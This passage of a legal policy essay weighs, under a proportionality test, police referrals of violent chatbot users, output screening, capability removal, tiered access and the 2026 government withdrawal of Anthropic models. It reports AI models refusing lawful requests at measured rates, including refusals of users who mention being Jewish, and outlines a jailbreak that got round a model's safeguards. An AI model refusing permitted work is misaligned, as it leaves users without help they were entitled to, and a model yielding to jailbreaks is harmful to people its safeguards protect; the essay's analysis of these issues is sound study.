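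Some false alarms will be deliberate. When OpenAI announced its referral policy in 2025, Futurism asked how it would stop "swatters", who could pose as someone else and type violent threats to get that person raided. A reviewer who reads only the chat may be unable to detect the impersonation. A law that rewarded quick reporting over checking would make such abuse easier.

Most automated flags are wrong, so a duty to forward all of them would overwhelm the police with names. The reasoning in the passenger data judgment would require human review before any flag is forwarded.

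Child-safety reporting also does not show that scanning for violence would work as well. A hash match identifies a file that someone has already examined and that is illegal to possess, whereas a chat about violence is usually lawful and the reviewer has to predict what its author will do.

### Milder measures and the safeguards courts expect

OpenAI already uses several measures short of calling the police: it refuses to help, points the user to crisis services, bans the account or, for some teenagers, alerts a parent. Applying a necessity test would mean checking which of these could replace a referral to the police. In the Florida case, none could have done so if the threat was real, because the messages described an imminent attack. These measures are more promising for a user who is angry and isolated but has no plan.

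A parent or trusted contact who is told about a user's threat may know at once whether it is serious, but may also be the intended victim. In Tumbler Ridge, the attacker killed her mother and brother first. Where one exists, a health team trained in threat assessment would avoid that problem and be less frightening than armed officers.

If an attack may be minutes away, the company has to call the police immediately because there is no time to ask a judge. If the reviewers fear an attack at some point in the next year, there is time for a second reviewer to read the chats and for a judge to decide whether the police should learn the user's name. A law that drops the requirement of imminence should therefore add a slower procedure for dangers that are serious but not imminent.

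European human-rights law supports safeguards of this kind. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights examined how British intelligence agencies intercepted communications in bulk and searched them. The judges did not forbid bulk interception, but they found that the interference with privacy grows at each stage, from automatic collection, through searches using chosen terms (selectors), to an analyst reading a person's messages and the agency keeping or sharing the results. They required "end-to-end safeguards": an assessment of necessity and proportionality at every stage, independent authorisation at the outset, and supervision and independent review afterwards.

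The British system fell short because a minister rather than an independent body authorised the interception, warrant applications did not list the categories of selectors, and selectors linked to identifiable people needed no prior internal authorisation.

Applied to a compulsory chat scanner, the judgment suggests that an independent body would have to approve what the scanner looks for, and that someone would have to authorise in advance any search aimed at a named user. The companies' present arrangements, in which their own employees read the flags and their own employees hear the appeals, would not be enough. The analogy is imperfect, since the case concerned state agencies that gathered foreign intelligence, and states get more latitude there than in ordinary policing. (Whether a company that scans by choice owes its users the same protection is a separate issue.)

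*Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) sets a firmer limit. Russian law required messaging services to store the content of all messages for six months, give the security services access to it and help them decrypt it. The security service ordered Telegram to provide what it needed to read the messages of users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram said it could not do this for its end-to-end encrypted chats, which only the sender and recipient can read, without weakening the encryption for everyone. A Telegram user complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which found a violation of the right to private life. The court held that laws giving authorities general access to content without adequate safeguards impair the very essence of that right, and that weakening encryption for all users was disproportionate.

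Most chatbots are not end-to-end encrypted, because the company's computers have to read a message to answer it. *Podchasov* therefore does not prevent a company from scanning chats it can already read. It would matter if a company built a chatbot whose conversations its own staff could not open, and a government ordered it to abandon that design to allow scanning. The objection to weakening everyone's security for the sake of a few suspects would then apply almost unchanged.

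EU lawmakers have been arguing over a similar question since 2022. EU privacy rules generally forbid messaging services to scan private messages. A temporary 2021 regulation made an exception for companies that choose to look for child sexual abuse material, and an extension agreed in 2024 ran until 3 April 2026. Scanning after that date needs a further extension or a permanent law. The European Commission's 2022 proposal for a permanent law would have let authorities order services to scan messages, including encrypted ones. In 2023 the European Parliament took the position that such orders should cover only users or groups under reasonable suspicion and exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their position and favoured making the voluntary exception permanent.

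Neither Parliament nor the governments supported ordering companies to scan everyone, even for material that is illegal in itself and that hash-matching can often identify reliably. The most disputed part of the Commission's plan, the detection of grooming, is also the part most like a scanner for violent plans, because the software has to interpret a conversation. These rules cover messages between people, so they probably do not apply to a chat with a machine, but the opposition to them suggests that a compulsory violence scanner would meet strong resistance in the EU.

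### Imminent threats or credible plans

The effects of a duty to report depend mostly on the threshold for reporting. A company that reports only imminent threats will miss people who plan slowly or don't say when they will act. With a lower threshold, it will catch more of them but also send the police to more innocent people.

In the invented case, 90 planners and about 500 innocent users remain after scanning and review. The table shows what might happen to those 590 people under three different thresholds. Its figures are assumptions, except for those in the last row, which follow from the rows above.

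| Report the user if reviewers find | Planners reported | Planners missed | Innocent users reported | Extra innocent users for each extra planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An imminent threat | 30 | 70 | 20 | 0.7 |
| A credible plan backed by specific facts, with or without a date | 70 | 30 | 140 | 3 |
| Anything they cannot dismiss | 90 | 10 | 500 | 18 |

(The 10 planners missed in the last row are those whom the scanner never flagged.)

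The last column is more useful than the overall share of correct reports. Moving from the first threshold to the second adds 40 planners and 120 innocent users to those reported. Moving from the second to the third adds only 20 planners and 360 innocent users. Someone can accept the first change without accepting the second, but that choice is lost when the debate is only about whether to report.

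The harm from a wrongful report depends on how the police respond. A phone call or a quiet visit is unpleasant, but armed officers at the door can be dangerous. If the user is arrested for a threat she never meant to send to anyone, she may lose her job even if prosecutors drop the charge. A law could allow a lower threshold where the first response is a conversation with a trained officer and keep the higher one for raids and arrests. As the Federal Constitutional Court held in the sleeper case, a lighter interference requires less certain suspicion.

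That court's rule also supports the middle row over the third, because it requires specific facts even when lives are at stake. A user who names a school and describes how he will get a gun has supplied such facts, while one who writes long violent fantasies has not, although he may frighten the reviewer more. Existing law includes thresholds that do not require the harm to be imminent. German criminal law punishes people who credibly learn of a planned murder while it can still be prevented and fail to report it. California's later statute on therapists applies when there is a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

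The test gives strong reasons against reporting without human review, forwarding every suspicious chat, and leaving the whole process to the company's own staff. It also shows a weakness in a strict imminence rule, which would ignore a detailed plan because the planner has not mentioned a date. But the test cannot determine what ratio in the last column is acceptable. Two judges who accept every figure in the table could still disagree about whether three innocent people should have to answer to the police so that one more planner does. They may also interpret the same chat differently, which no reporting threshold can prevent.

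### People who stop confiding

The table assumes that people will keep typing the same things whatever the rule is, but some will stop. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when fear of consequences deters people from doing something lawful, such as telling a chatbot about violent thoughts they do not intend to act on.

Jonathon Penney measured such an effect in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016). He counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when the press revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Traffic fell abruptly by 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation, and the longer-term trend also turned downwards. Reading about terrorism is lawful, so most of the lost visits were presumably innocent. However, the study concerns encyclopaedia readers and state surveillance, and people who want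 help from an AI system may have stronger reasons to keep talking.

Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014) compared homicide rates across American states and years, using the fact that states adopted duty-to-warn rules for therapists at different times after *Tarasoff*. Edwards estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%. Patients might hide their violent thoughts or avoid treatment, and therapists might avoid dangerous patients, so a rule meant to prevent killings could cause some. The size of the effect calls for caution, because only a minority of killers would have been in therapy, and states that passed these laws may have differed in other ways. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a duty to report can only save lives.

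A rough calculation shows that the middle threshold could lose its advantage over the strict one even if very few of the users it silences go on to commit attacks. In the earlier example, the police stopped 80 attacks after receiving the names of 90 planners. At that rate, the middle threshold prevents about 36 more attacks than the strict one. Suppose 50,000 users tell the chatbot about violent thoughts without planning anything, and the middle threshold frightens all of them into silence. If just one in 1,400 then commits an attack that a conversation would have prevented, those attacks cancel the gain. Nobody knows whether the true rate is higher or lower, or how often talking to a chatbot prevents violence. A chatbot's responses can also make violence more likely. Judge Corley said a central issue in the Tumbler Ridge cases was how ChatGPT responded to a user who presented herself as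 a minor struggling with her mental health.

Planners may also stop mentioning their plans. If more than 57% of the 70 planners in the middle row did so, that row's threshold would catch fewer planners than the strict one does now.

AI companies could measure some of the effects of referring users to the police. OpenAI could compare how often users bring up violent thoughts before and after a well-publicised referral, and check whether those who stop also stop using the crisis resources it offers. A parliament that imposes a duty to report could require these figures, along with the number of referrals and what the police found, and let the duty expire unless the evidence supports renewing it. In its treatment of self-harm in 2025, OpenAI assumed that some people are safer if they can speak without the police hearing. For users with violent thoughts, the companies have mostly assumed the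 opposite, and they have published little that would show whether that assumption is right.

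## Screening what AI systems say

A company can also refuse to answer a worrying user without reporting them. A wrongful refusal usually harms a user much less than a wrongful report, because declining to explain how to make a poison, for example, doesn't involve the police. But screening affects far more conversations, most of them with people who pose no danger, and it limits what they can learn.

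### How screens work and fail

Companies screen output in two main ways. They train the model to decline certain requests, often reinforcing the training with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company adds to every conversation. They also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block anything in a forbidden category. For example, the classifiers described in Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

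Either kind of screen can let a harmful answer through or block a lawful one. Researchers call the second error over-refusal when the model itself declines to answer. A classifier typically gives each text a score, and the company chooses the score at which blocking starts. Lowering that threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more lawful ones, so reducing both errors at once requires a better classifier.

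According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knowingly blocked almost all biology questions when it launched its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, because helping someone build a biological weapon could be catastrophic. A less capable model answered the blocked questions instead. The company called the probably harmless questions that it blocked anyway a "safety margin". In August it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists could not yet rely on Fable 5.

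### How often models refuse lawful requests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports tests of the model on clearly harmful requests and on sensitive but acceptable ones, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the acceptable ones. With the system prompt of the company's consumer app, it gave a harmless response to 99.53% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the acceptable ones.

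These figures exclude the separate classifiers, which companies publish less about. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average at launch, a figure that includes both correct and mistaken blocks. In the 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic researchers tested an earlier version on 10,000 machine-written attempts to obtain forbidden weapons information. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals in a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

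Independent researchers have found much higher rates in some open-weight models, which anyone can download. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 of these models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. The table gives results for four of them on OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that look harmful, though most are not.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered harmfully |
| --- | --- | --- |
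| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two error rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). Airavata refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to more than one in ten harmful ones. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe. (The refusal figures are also the firmer ones. Two AI judges graded the responses, and they agreed well on refusals but much less on which answers were harmful.)

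OR-Bench overstates how often an ordinary user would be refused, because it was built from prompts that are likely to confuse a model. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, also used real documents. They split 200 criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court into 1,652 paragraphs and asked four small models to extract the key information. Llama 3.1 refused 19.0% of the time, and 40.3% when the prompt stated that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court. In English, the rate with that statement was 69.0%. Two of the other models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, almost never refused.

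Models that take spoken input can also refuse harmless queries. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of harmless spoken queries that resemble harmful ones, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.80% of the queries and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.40%.

Averages can also hide who gets refused. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote only that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish.

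### Whether AI output is protected speech

The proportionality test applies only if a measure interferes with a right, and it is unclear whether blocking a chatbot's answer does. The company might claim the answer as its own speech, or the user might claim a right to receive it. It is also possible that the law does not protect a chatbot's answer at all.

An American court considered whether a chatbot's output is protected speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son, who had had long exchanges with one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss the main claims on that ground, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech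 Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) recounts. The company had compared chatbots with other protected media, but Courthouse News quotes her as writing that it had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and she was "not prepared to hold" that they were.

However, according to the Free Speech Center, she found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech". The order left open the main question of whether the output is speech, and if it is not, that right would matter little.

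*When Chatbots Talk*, by midwesterncitizen, notes that Garcia's lawyers had pointed to *Miles v. City Council of Augusta*. In that 1983 case, a federal appeals court remarked that a talking cat named Blackie was not a person and had no right to free speech. The comparison works against a claim that the chatbot itself has rights, but a free speech argument doesn't need that claim. It can rest on the rights of the people who designed the chatbot and the people who read what it writes.

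AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling "misses the mark". The free-speech group FIRE filed a brief arguing that the judge had broken with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such an order immediately. The parties settled before any higher court ruled, so the order binds no other judge.

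The users' claim seems stronger than the company's, since nobody at the company chose or even saw the sentences a user receives. It also has a precedent in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to people who asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the readers' rights and did not have to decide whether the foreign senders had any. In Europe, Article 11 of the EU Charter expressly protects the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it.

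These rights mainly limit the state. If a chatbot declines to answer a question because of the company's own policy, the user has no First Amendment claim against the company. The company may even have a right to screen the chatbot's answers, because in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of which posts to display in its main feeds as expression.

A law requiring screening would be different, and such laws may be coming. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 American states this year, some of which would prohibit certain content for minors. A law that bans answers on a lawful subject would normally face strict scrutiny if chatbot output is protected speech, but the state would need little more than a rational reason if it is not.

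### What EU judges require of filters

The closest European precedents concern copyright. SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for composers and other artists, sought an order requiring the internet provider Scarlet to stop its customers from sharing music files illegally. Scarlet would have had to filter all its customers' communications, indefinitely and at its own expense. In *Scarlet Extended v SABAM* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law did not allow such an order. The filter would have burdened Scarlet's freedom to conduct a business and its customers' right to data protection, and it might also have blocked lawful communications. In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), the Court rejected a similar filter for a social network.

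EU lawmakers then passed a copyright directive in 2019. Article 17 makes large content-sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless they make best efforts to keep out works that rightholders have identified. Much of the controversy during the drafting concerned "upload filters", according to Verfassungsblog's *Between Filters and Fundamental Rights* (2022). Poland asked the Court to annul the parts of the article that in effect required such filters.

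In *Republic of Poland v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected Poland's challenge. It accepted that platforms with very large numbers of uploads have to check them automatically, and that this prior review limits users' freedom of expression. It then applied the test in Article 52(1) of the Charter. According to the summary in IPPT's *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the limitation had a basis in law and respected the essence of the right. The Court also found the limitation necessary, because the milder duties Poland preferred would have protected copyright less effectively.

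The system's safeguards made it proportionate. The directive requires lawful uploads to stay available, and the Court of Justice of the European Union read this as ruling out measures that block lawful content during uploading. Rightholders must first supply the relevant information. A platform does not have to block material if it would need to make its own independent assessment to establish that the material is unlawful. Users can complain and take disputes to an out-of-court body or a judge.

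In paragraph 86, the Court repeated the warning from the SABAM cases that a filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content would violate freedom of expression. EDRi's *What happens next with upload filters in the EU* reads the judgment as limiting filters to clear infringements, and reports that the legal scholar Martin Husovec questioned whether anyone can build the filter the Court describes. The judges set no maximum error rate, nor did they limit wrong matches in the passenger data case two months later. Read literally, the duty to keep lawful uploads available permits no mistakes, a standard no automatic filter can meet.

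A law requiring chatbots to block "dangerous" answers would be hard to reconcile with this judgment. A copyright filter compares an upload with a work that a rightholder has supplied, but a chatbot filter usually has nothing to compare an answer with and has to estimate what a reader might do with it. The precedent is not an exact match, though, because platforms filter what users say to each other, while a chatbot company filters its own product's output. The company's duty to make a safe product might justify more screening than a platform's duty to protect somebody else's copyright.

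### Choosing an error rate

In March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop people from profiting from the pandemic. Its automated systems blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for medical workers, while letting some scammers' advertisements through. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) uses the episode to argue that content moderation on a large platform will always produce both kinds of error.

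Douek's argument starts from the scale of content moderation. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content, or about 1.1 million a day. If only 1% of those actions were wrong, it made 11,000 mistakes a day. More caution would reduce these mistakes but leave more harmful posts online. The people who write the rules are therefore choosing an error rate, and Douek wants them to choose it openly and justify it for the system as a whole. She contrasts this with the American habit of treating each post as overriding competing interests. In an interview on Tech Policy Press' *The Sunday Show*, she said the paper grew out of frustration with endless arguments about whether a platform should have left up a particular post.

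She argues that proportionality also makes it easier to defend measures short of removal, such as warning labels or reduced circulation. For a chatbot, one such measure is passing a question to a weaker model.

A wrongly blocked user could object that rights belong to people rather than systems. If a chatbot refuses to explain a patient's lab results, it doesn't help her that it answered 99.66% of similar requests. Her complaint is stronger because the answer was blocked in advance. *Content Moderation Online* (Chiao and Harel, 2023) distinguishes preventing objectionable speech, which works as censorship, from punishing it afterwards. Someone who faces punishment has at least spoken, and a court can examine what she said, but a refused answer may never exist, so nobody can check whether it would have done any harm.

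Douek's main point holds despite this objection, because a right never to be wrongly blocked would rule out every screen. But the patient still has a claim even if the error rate is acceptable, just as a prisoner can still appeal even if wrongful convictions are rare. She can ask to be told about the block and to have someone correct it. She can also object if people like her suffer far more errors than others, as the Swiss lawyers would with Llama 3.1.

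Douek accepts some of this, since she wants stronger procedures for heavier sanctions such as closing an account. The *Poland* judgment likewise combines limits on the filter with a complaint procedure for individual users. Chatbot users first need to know that a screen has intervened. Anthropic initially gave Fable 5 some safeguards that were invisible to users, because it could aim these more narrowly and block fewer harmless requests. The company later called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It expected visible safeguards to cause more false positives for a while, since people can work around them more easily. Judged by error rates alone, the change made the system worse, but it gave wrongly blocked users a chance to complain.

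### Where to set the threshold

Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 illustrate the choice. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests on sensitive subjects, of which 1,000 are harmful. The first two rows of the table use the measured rates with and without the system prompt. The prompt makes the screen stricter, much as a lower threshold would. The third row uses invented rates for a still stricter setting, which would handle 99.9% of harmful requests safely but refuse 5% of lawful ones.

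| Setting | Harmful answers given | Lawful requests refused | Extra refusals for each extra harmful answer prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 53 | 0 | – |
| With system prompt | 5 | 3,400 | 70 |
| Stricter setting | 1 | 50,000 | 12,600 |

The results depend heavily on the share of requests that are harmful. If 100,000 of the million requests were harmful, the system prompt would cause less than one wrongful refusal for each harmful answer it prevented.

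A law requiring the stricter setting would first need to define "harmful" clearly. A company's own definition may cover much lawful material. Anthropic, for example, graded conservatively and counted as failures some answers that discouraged drug use but included practical detail, such as how to make an injection safer. Health charities publish similar advice. A legislature could aim to prevent serious injuries, but a statute that simply banned harmful answers would leave companies unsure what was banned and encourage them to refuse too much.

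Both the system prompt and the stricter setting would pass the suitability step, because each prevents some harmful answers. But the benefit depends on what those answers would have added. Blocking a drug dose that appears on the first page of a web search may not prevent any injury.

The necessity step is more demanding here than it was for the chat scanner, because screens often differ in quality as well as strictness. In Anthropic's tests with the consumer app's system prompt, an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, gave harmless responses to 99.20% of harmful requests and refused 1.54% of acceptable ones. Fable 5.1 did better on both measures. When a company can use the better screen, the worse one fails even the strict reading of necessity. The low correlation that Al Hasan and Biswas found suggests that many models could improve on both measures too.

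A screen that is necessary at launch can also become unnecessary within weeks. Anthropic says that without its broad biology classifier it would have had to delay Fable 5's release by weeks or months, which would have restricted users even more. Once Anthropic had a classifier that made far fewer mistakes and still generally caught dangerous requests, it could no longer defend the old one as necessary. A law that permitted a broad screen at launch could require the company to test narrower versions regularly and switch when one worked as well.

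A single threshold for every subject is also hard to defend at this step. The company could keep the stricter setting for questions about dangerous pathogens and use the milder one for questions about medicines. This would not weaken the protection against pathogens.

After that, only balancing can determine where to stop, and Alexy's formula gives little help. Suppose a judge treats one refused answer as a light interference (1) with a right of moderate weight (2), and weighs it against the risk that a harmful answer helps someone to kill. Even on the weakest evidence of that risk, the relative weight of the user's right is (1 × 2 × 1) ÷ (4 × 4 × ¼) = 0.5, which is below 1, so the formula favours screening. The formula doesn't include the number of people a measure affects, so the result is the same whether the screen refuses 3,400 lawful requests or 50,000.

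The last column of the table is a better guide. For ordinary questions about drugs, 12,600 refusals are plainly too many to prevent one answer that the user could probably find elsewhere, and even 70 is debatable. For questions about making a pathogen more dangerous, 12,600 might be acceptable if tests showed that the model could give a malicious user real help. Anthropic reports that its assessments of Fable 5 showed this. Without such evidence, the company would be relying on the mere possibility of catastrophe, which the German judges in the sleeper case rejected as a basis for serious interference with rights.

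It also matters how the refusals are distributed among users. If 50,000 people each lose one answer, most can look it up elsewhere. If 500 toxicologists each lose 100, the chatbot becomes nearly useless for their work, and the judge should no longer call the interference light. A more lenient threshold for everyone would help them only by letting more harmful answers through. Giving vetted toxicologists separate access would restore their answers without loosening the screen for anyone else.

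## Restricting what AI systems can do

A company can offer one model in several versions, so it can give toxicologists separate access. It can also leave an ability out of a model or delay the release until it has run more tests. Governments can request or order such restrictions, and in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release.

### Removing abilities, vetting users and delaying release

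In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test but did not eliminate its hacking ability.

Removal has an advantage over a filter, because no clever wording can bring out knowledge that a model lacks. But Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on 4 November, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that models trained without text related to biological weapons withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, but could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. Removal also weakens the model for everybody, so a hospital's security team loses the same abilities as a hacker.

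Vetting users avoids that problem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Under this approach, called tiered access, what a model will do depends on who is using it. Ordinary users seem to lose little on most tasks. For example, in a test of scientific research work reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

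Approved users give up some privacy in return, because Anthropic stores their Mythos data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. A researcher who works alone may find it hard to qualify, since the company describes applicants as organisations.

OpenAI planned a general launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 but delayed it at the US government's request, first giving the model only to a small group of partners. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a report that the government approved a broad launch about two weeks later.

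### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the earlier models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

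Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the disagreement over how serious it was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor software flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

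Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes later tests in which weaker models such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic was defending its own product, but others can check its results by running the same prompts on the same models.

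On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a select group. The group consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

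A court applying the proportionality test would have had doubts about the order's legal basis. Commerce used export law, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, yet barred foreigners of every nationality. Users also receive only answers to their questions, never the model's weights or code, and the export authorities have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

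Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions and training their own model on the answers. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because the rules on exports to foreigners inside the country exclude compiled software, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible, but notes that in January the House of Representatives thought it necessary to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access.

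Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the most advanced models and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. After Commerce's action against Anthropic and the delay of GPT-5.6, critics described the result as licensing in practice. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished, so it was unclear even which models it covered. A developer cannot adjust its conduct to a rule it has not seen, and would have trouble proving that officials had applied it unfairly.

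Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was made without a formal testing process or agreed threshold. Sacks's account, if true, would justify urgency but not the lack of a standard, since Congress could have given Commerce the power to suspend a model briefly on stated grounds.

### Whose rights a restriction affects

Forcing a developer to withdraw a model limits its freedom to conduct a business, which Article 16 of the EU Charter protects. It also deprives scientists of a research tool and users of a source of information. The June order also discriminated by nationality, and Rozenshtein warned that such controls could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

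Restrictions protect people's rights to life and property from attacks carried out with the model's help. But the same rights can count against a restriction. If a hospital uses Mythos to find the security holes in its network before criminals do, taking Mythos away endangers its patients. This conflict didn't really arise in the scanner case, where privacy was on one side and safety on the other.

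Developers may also claim a right to publish a model. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley in the 1990s, needed a licence under export law to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. According to Lawfare, a federal district court held that both were speech and that the licensing requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction imposed before publication. A panel of the appeals court agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules.

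Programmers exchange ideas by reading and writing source code, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Another Lawfare article nevertheless argues that language models have a strong claim to count as pure speech, because they are models of expressive activity. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. That is sensible, because a government that approves models could base approval on their political output. Published standards, quick decisions and access to a judge would make this harder, with little loss of safety.

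### A vast harm with almost no record

Critics of powerful models fear, at worst, a catastrophe such as a pandemic that someone starts with an AI system's help. Courts already find it hard to weigh such harms, and they also have no past catastrophes of this kind from which to estimate how likely one is.

Suppose AI models have been able to help with an attack of this kind for four years, and none has happened. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is compatible with any rate from practically zero to about 0.75 attacks a year, and the upper rate would mean a 53% chance of at least one attack in any given year. Even this calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, although each new model may be more capable than the last.

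Two principles from earlier steps then conflict. A precautionary regulator demands less proof as the possible harm grows, while Alexy's epistemic law requires more proof as the interference with rights becomes more severe. The two barely conflict for a light measure, such as asking a company to run extra tests. But for a ban on a model that millions of people use, both apply at full strength, and the regulator can follow one only by disregarding the other.

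The harm may also be irreversible, and so may a decision to release a model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did. But developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down advanced models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). Waiting for an incident solves the problem of evidence, but it doesn't prevent the first catastrophe. A shutdown order would also achieve little against a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

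### Precaution and the risks it creates

The best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, states that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), EU judges upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed because it might create resistant bacteria that would endanger people, although nobody had proved this. But they held that a precautionary measure cannot rest on "mere conjecture". Like the German court in the sleeper case, they accepted uncertainty about the danger but required some facts.

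The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. A drug regulator that demands years of trials protects patients from harmful medicines, but also lets some die waiting for effective ones. A principle that requires precautions against every possible serious harm would forbid both approving a new drug and withholding it.

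The objection is especially strong for AI because the same ability can often be used for both attack and defence. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for keeping a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely, and for dropping export controls that miss their aims and cause serious unintended harm. The argument is strong in cybersecurity, where defenders can use a model to repair software before anyone attacks it. It is weaker for biological weapons, because defenders cannot build up people's immunity as quickly as they can fix software.

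Sunstein still accepts special caution about catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, and about irreversible harm, where it can be worth giving something up to keep options open. Delay is one way to do this, and a small calculation shows when the benefit outweighs what is lost by waiting.

Suppose a model would bring 10 points of benefit a month, and three months of testing would reliably reveal whether it is dangerous. Waiting for the results would forgo 30 points of benefit. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance the model is dangerous. If publishing the weights of a dangerous model would do 1,000 points of harm, waiting avoids an expected loss of 50 points and is worthwhile. If the company instead runs the model on its own servers and could withdraw it after 100 points of harm, waiting avoids an expected loss of only 5 points, so the company should release it now.

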